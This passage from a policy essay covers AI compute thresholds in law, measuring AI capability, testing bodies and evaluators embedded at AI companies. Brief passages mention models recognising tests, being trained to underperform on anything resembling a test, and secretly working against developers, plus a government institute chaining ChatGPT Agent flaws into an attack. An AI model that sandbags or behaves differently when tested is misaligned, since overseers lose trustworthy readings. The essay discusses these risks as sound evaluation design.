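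Finding out how a company uses a site is even harder. Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Satellite images can't show how they divide the chips, or whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Rental agreements are often secret. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures don't show how much compute went into any one model.

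A site's capacity sets an upper limit on what its owner could train there. Colossus 2 can perform about 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second in the 8-bit format that Epoch believes most leading developers use for training. If all its chips worked on one model at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10^25 operations in a little over three hours and match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about a week. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on the size of data centres, but not a limit of 10^25 or even 10^26 FLOP per model, because a developer could exceed that at the largest sites within days without any change visible from above. Inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the company to enforce a limit per model.

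### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the same figure in the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, number of users or other features.

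The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but use it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They also allow exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

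On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on general-purpose models, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The main American state laws set a threshold ten times higher than the European one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Llama 3 405B is therefore above the European threshold and below the American ones, but nobody has shown that danger begins at either number.

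### Why a fixed line goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes too lax in one way and too strict in another. It becomes too strict because it covers more ordinary models as the most advanced ones improve. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that rises every year while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission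 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 / r^t FLOP after t years.

| Years later | Three times more efficient each year | Six times more efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
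| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the faster rate, a developer could reproduce the capability within three years using less than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's lower threshold. Regulators would then have no compute-based reason to treat the model as general-purpose, let alone risky.

Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold efficiency gain each year. Their range of five to fourteen months allows yearly gains from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Estimates based on benchmark scores, which also capture gains from better training data, can be higher, at around sixfold. Researchers would need compute figures for recent models to settle the matter, and companies keep those secret.

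A larger AI model may not be much more capable than others released at about the same time. Grok 4's developer used more training data than anyone before, yet evaluators did not find the model markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had found through experiments. Such experiments can make a company's next model much better, but spending on them may not appear in any one model's training compute.

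Training compute also leaves out the work a model does after training. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores varied widely with its reasoning effort, although its training compute stayed the same. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, but not the operations a model performs when it answers a question. The capacity to run AI agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips, so a count of operations measures it only partly. Epoch estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

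### Tonnes of CFCs, not ozone lost

Compute is more like the tonnes of CFCs that factories produced than the ozone lost, because it measures a cause of the danger. It is practical to limit because inspectors can count the chips that the few large producers make. The Montreal Protocol likewise limited the chemicals that deplete ozone rather than ozone loss itself.

The comparison between computing power and CFCs has limits. A tonne of a given CFC did much the same damage whatever its year of production, but a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. CFCs also spread through the whole atmosphere, which let scientists detect illegal production. Nothing similar accumulates from AI training, so analysts have to find the data centres one by one. People can also copy a finished model without training it again, so someone who steals one gains its capabilities without adding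 to the world's total training compute.

Most importantly, scientists could trace the effects of CFCs all the way to cancer, but they are unsure how compute affects a model's capabilities and cannot trace its effects as far as harm. The same data centre could train a model that designs medicines or one that breaks into hospital computer systems, and no one could tell which from its electricity use.

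Compute still has two advantages over tests. Governments can apply a compute limit before training begins, when there is no model to test, and the count stays the same even if a model detects that it is being measured. Data centres as large as Colossus 2, which Epoch estimates cost 36 billion dollars, are also hard to hide. These are good reasons to use compute in limits and inspections, provided that officials keep updating the numbers.

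Regulators could keep a threshold current by tying it to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a median of 14 to 16 models released in the coming years would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, so regulators' workload would stay manageable. But they would have to know the size of that run, and the threshold would rise even if older capabilities remained dangerous. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could help with a serious cyberattack, it would fall below the threshold once someone else trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, even though it would be no safer than before.

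Regulators can reasonably treat high training compute as a reason to examine a model, but low compute is a poor reason not to examine one.

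## How a shared measure of AI capability could be made and trusted

Regulators who use compute to decide which models to examine still need a way to examine them, and rival companies and governments would have to accept the result. Ozone scientists earned such acceptance by following a common handbook and comparing their instruments side by side. Some AI researchers now want to develop a metrology, or science of measurement, for their field.

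Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and five other researchers drafted *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities, and revised it with comments from more than 100 people at a conference in April 2025. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They agreed that current measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Better measurements would also help developers, because regulators who can't measure a risk precisely have to leave a wide safety margin.

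Progress toward a shared measure may be slow. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex.

### What kind of number a score is

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the more basic question of what arithmetic an AI score allows. On an ordinal scale, such as a leaderboard, only the order means anything. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, but zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as those used for energy use and training time, has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. In Perrier's example, a capability score could at best be on an interval scale,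 and only if a statistical model of the answers supports it.

A law against models "twice as capable" as today's best would need a ratio scale, but a law against models that score above 160 would need only a scale that ranks models reliably. The objection that nobody has shown AI index points to be equal in size therefore weakens claims about the speed of progress more than the case for a legal limit.

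It may not even be possible to rank models reliably by capability. If one model is better at hacking and another at biology, neither is more capable overall, and Perrier accepts that a single scale may be impossible. The sensible response is to publish separate scores for the abilities that matter most, such as cyberattack, biology and AI research.

Two famous clocks give a number with no measurement behind it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947, with midnight standing for global catastrophe. The artist who drew it chose seven minutes to midnight largely because it looked good. The clock also stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In January 2025 the experts who set it moved it from 90 seconds to 89, though they had no instrument that could measure so small a change in danger. IMD, a Swiss business school, launched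 a similar AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight and had moved it to 20 a year later. Its staff follow technical and regulatory news, but another group could not calculate the same time from the same news. Such clocks are good at attracting attention, but a government could not base a limit on them.

### A workable procedure

Most parts of a better procedure exist, but nobody has put them together. It would start with several hundred secret tasks, and the testers would replace perhaps a third of them each year. DualChem, a secret test that the company Scale AI built with the US government's AI institute, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Leading models answer about half of them correctly, and the best about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In July 2026 the US standards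 agency, NIST, also began testing models on data that it keeps from their developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first subjects, so the programme is more a trial of the method than a test of danger.

Test tasks are harder to hide from the developer than from the public, because testers usually reach an advanced model through its developer's computers, which receive every question. *The Singapore Consensus* therefore recommends double-blind testing, in which the testers can't access the model's parameters and the developer can't see which tests they run. The methods seem feasible, but engineers still have to build the systems, and testers and developers have to agree on how much access each test needs.

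New tasks may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so the testers would run some old models on them every year as fixed reference points. An old model doesn't change, so if its score moves, the tasks are responsible. Two such models can fix an interval scale, much as freezing and boiling water fix the Celsius scale. Suppose the testers have defined model A as 100 and model B as 120, and this year's tasks give them raw scores of −0.5 and 1.5. The conversion is then:

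scale score = 10 × raw score + 105

A new model with a raw score of 2.7 gets 132. A third old model serves as a check. If it scored 110 last year and its raw score is now 0.9, the formula gives 114, which means the new tasks have distorted the scale by four points. The testers should find out why before they publish anything.

Epoch AI already anchors its index to two models, and METR re-estimated older models' time horizons when it enlarged its task set. The best reference models would be ones anyone can download, because every laboratory could keep a copy and no company could withdraw or alter it.

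Several laboratories would then test the same new model. Metrologists have a standard check for whether two results agree:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their 95% margins of error. The results agree if E is between −1 and 1. If one laboratory reports 141 ± 5 and another 132 ± 4, E is 9 / 6.4, or 1.4. Either a laboratory has understated its error or the two have measured different things.

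Testers have tried parts of this. In November 2024, government institutes from several countries jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models but saw worrying behaviour from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models ranked conflicting instructions well but were weaker at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. Because each company used its own tests, neither could confirm the other's results. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.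 Rivals will evidently accept the same assessor, at least when taking part is voluntary.

The published margin of error should cover more than the choice of tasks. If the tasks contribute 3 points of uncertainty, differences between laboratories 4 and the harness 5, and the three are independent, the total is √(9 + 16 + 25), or about 7 points. METR's published error ranges mostly reflect the tasks and the number of attempts, but Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the harness can matter more than either.

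Researchers can test a measure by using it to predict results they haven't seen. In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which Stanford AIMS ran from September to November 2026, teams submitted code that estimated the chance that an AI system had answered a given question correctly. The organisers scored the estimates on answers they had never released, using the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a team that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Analysis of the entries starts in December. A measure that predicted unseen answers well would pass a test like the one astronomers passed when they found the asteroid 2024 YR4 where they had calculated it would be.

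The last part of the procedure is an agreed level for taking action. A company can plan for a known limit and is less likely to suspect favouritism when the government applies it. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of its cyber capabilities. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomed the intervention but pointed out that the government had not defined what makes a model safe to release. By early August the government had a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

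### Who would take the reading

The testers would need access to unreleased models and the trust of rivals. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered the related question of who should host an annual scientific report on advanced AI. They wanted a host that was competent, independent, able to withstand political and commercial disputes, and open to countries around the world.

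Pouget and colleagues found that no candidate met all four criteria, though they called their ratings initial indications. They rated the network of government AI institutes strong at withstanding disputes but weak on global membership. They rated the OECD strong on competence and mixed on the other criteria. The International Science Council, which coordinates scientific bodies, was strong on independence and membership, but its competence for this task was uncertain. They recommended a broad report that governments would help write through the United Nations and a faster report on advanced AI by independent scientists.

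Two such reports now exist, alongside several bodies that test models themselves.

| Body | Basis of its work | Control and membership | Recent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests, by agreement with developers | British government | Tests of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| US institute (CAISSI) | Its own tests, by agreement with developers | US government | DualChem, with Scale AI |
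| International network of institutes (NAAIMES) | Members' tests and experience | Nine countries and the EU | First best-practice guide, July 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Existing research | Independent experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | Second edition, February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research | 40 experts from every region | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
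| METR | Its own tests, on terms agreed with each company | Nonprofit | New time horizons, November 2026 |

Governments have dropped the word "safety" from several of these names. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's new name better fits the task of measurement. OpenAI published its own advice, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), two months before the network's guide, so a company being tested is also helping to write the rules for testing.

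The British and American institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers, so a company can stop giving them access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what such access can achieve. The American institute found two security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time.

Neither international report could supply the reading, because each is a review of existing evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* also depends on one of the testing bodies, the British institute, which is its secretariat (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's members serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report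 sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel has a scientific role and no power to regulate (Engadget, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

That makes the panel more like UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, than like the report Pouget and colleagues had recommended. They wanted governments to approve the UN's text, as governments do for the main climate reports, because governments find it harder to dismiss conclusions they have approved. They thought UNSCEAR's model, in which governments comment on drafts but do not approve them, suited a stable field like radiation science better than AI. UNSCEAR also had an easier start because its scientists could compare strontium-90 readings that laboratories in many countries had made in the same unit. The UN's AI panel has no equivalent, and *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments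 to act*, in The Indian Express, quotes the panel's first report as calling the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

The existing bodies would do best to divide the work. The government institutes and nonprofits such as METR could run the tests, and the two scientific groups could interpret the results for everyone else. To protect company secrets, Pouget and colleagues propose that trusted intermediaries collect developers' data, then aggregate and anonymise it before release. The biggest gap is China, which builds advanced models but does not belong to the network.

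### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has shown that an outside evaluator can criticise a developer in public. In May 2026, it judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because that part relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, according to METR's note. The Atomic Energy Commission could also decide which fallout results to release, though it was assessing its own work.

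In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with about the same access as employees. Anthropic has done more to keep this promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have offices, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction.

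Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists financial independence among Anthropic's own requirements, and the Accenture arrangement is hard to reconcile with that. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and whom the banks can't choose or dismiss, but it admits that the comparison is imperfect.

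OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, but they may study only agreed models, periods and questions, and speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may remove supporting evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks checking its alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

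Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the work as meeting its obligations under the White House accord. The accord requires less than Altman had promised.

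Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the dismissals give their colleagues a reason to tell evaluators less.

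Embedded evaluators could make a common measure of AI capability more reliable. Only someone inside a company can confirm that the model being tested is the one the company uses, search the model's training data for leaked tasks, or check its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Embedded evaluators would not produce a common measure themselves, since each team works in one company and studies different things.

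Money is a smaller obstacle than it was. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. A permanent service would still need steady funding, preferably from a levy on all large developers, so that no developer could withhold money if the service criticized it.

### Training to the test, secrecy and rival states

Once a score matters, developers will train their models to do well on it. Secret tasks limit this, and reference models help to expose it. Suppose old reference models, trained before any of the tasks were public, do equally well on last year's published tasks and this year's secret ones. If a new model scores 85% on the published tasks and 60% on the secret ones, the extra 25 points probably come from training on the published tasks.

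The incentive reverses if a high score leads to restrictions. A developer would then prefer a low score, and could get one by setting the model up badly or training it to hold back on anything that resembles a test. Testers would have to choose their own harness and try hard to draw out the model's best work. Customers provide another check, because a company can't easily advertise abilities it claims not to have found in testing. That check is only partial, since a company could keep its most capable model for internal use.

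Secret tasks also prevent outsiders from checking the test. To reduce this problem, the testers could publish a digital fingerprint of the task file before each round, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They would publish the tasks themselves on retiring them a year later. Anyone could then confirm that these were the original tasks, look for mistakes and rerun the downloadable models. Faults like those in SWE-bench Verified would still come to light, though late. If each laboratory wrote its own tasks, a fault in one set would be less likely to affect every result.

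Trust is harder to establish between rival states, because China has little reason to accept an American institute's figure for a Chinese model, and the reverse is also true. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned the tests that each could detect for itself, and a measure of AI capability that each side could check for itself might work too. American and Chinese laboratories could each write secret tasks and run them on the same downloadable reference models. If their results agreed, each side would have reason to trust the other's method before revealing anything about its best systems. Matching results would not prove that either side had declared its best system, so any agreement would also need inspections or a way to monitor large data centres.

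*The Singapore Consensus*, whose contributors included Chinese and American researchers, identifies carefully defined risk thresholds as something competitors may want to share, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. The contributors spoke for themselves, not their governments, but their agreement suggests that scientists would not be the main obstacle to a shared measure.

Published scores could also speed up the race by showing investors who is ahead and rivals what is possible. To limit this, the testers could announce only whether a model had passed an agreed level and give the exact figure to governments, but the public would then lose much of the record it needs to check the trend. That seems too much to give up when companies already advertise their best scores on the day they launch a model. Secrecy is easier to justify for methods of drawing out dangerous abilities,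 which *The Singapore Consensus* treats as potentially too sensitive to share.

### Acting before the proof

The UN panel warned in July that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma. Early precautions may turn out to be useless, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Work on a better measure could delay action further if governments treated the unfinished measure as a reason to do nothing.

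The best reply is to decide in advance what governments will do when the measure reaches a given level, and to set that level low enough to leave them time to act. Suppose they want stronger safeguards in place before any model reaches a 40-hour time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, and it takes three months to test a model and install the safeguards, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in that time. Governments would therefore have to act at 24 hours. If the measured horizon might also be only half the true one, they would have to act when it reached 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A more precise measure would let them wait longer, which gives developers a reason to support one.

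The 40-hour threshold would be a convention, since nobody knows whether danger begins there. Astronomers use a similar convention when they issue an asteroid warning at a 1% chance of impact. Governments could revise the threshold as evidence came in. They would also need a rule for unclear results. The most cautious rule is to treat a model as over the threshold until tests show otherwise. Several companies did this voluntarily in 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026).

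A company can also abandon a commitment it made only to itself. OpenAI's November agreements gave evaluators less than Altman had promised nine weeks earlier, and nobody could make the company do more. An action level would be more reliable if a law set it, an outside laboratory took the reading, and the developer had no say in whether the result counted.
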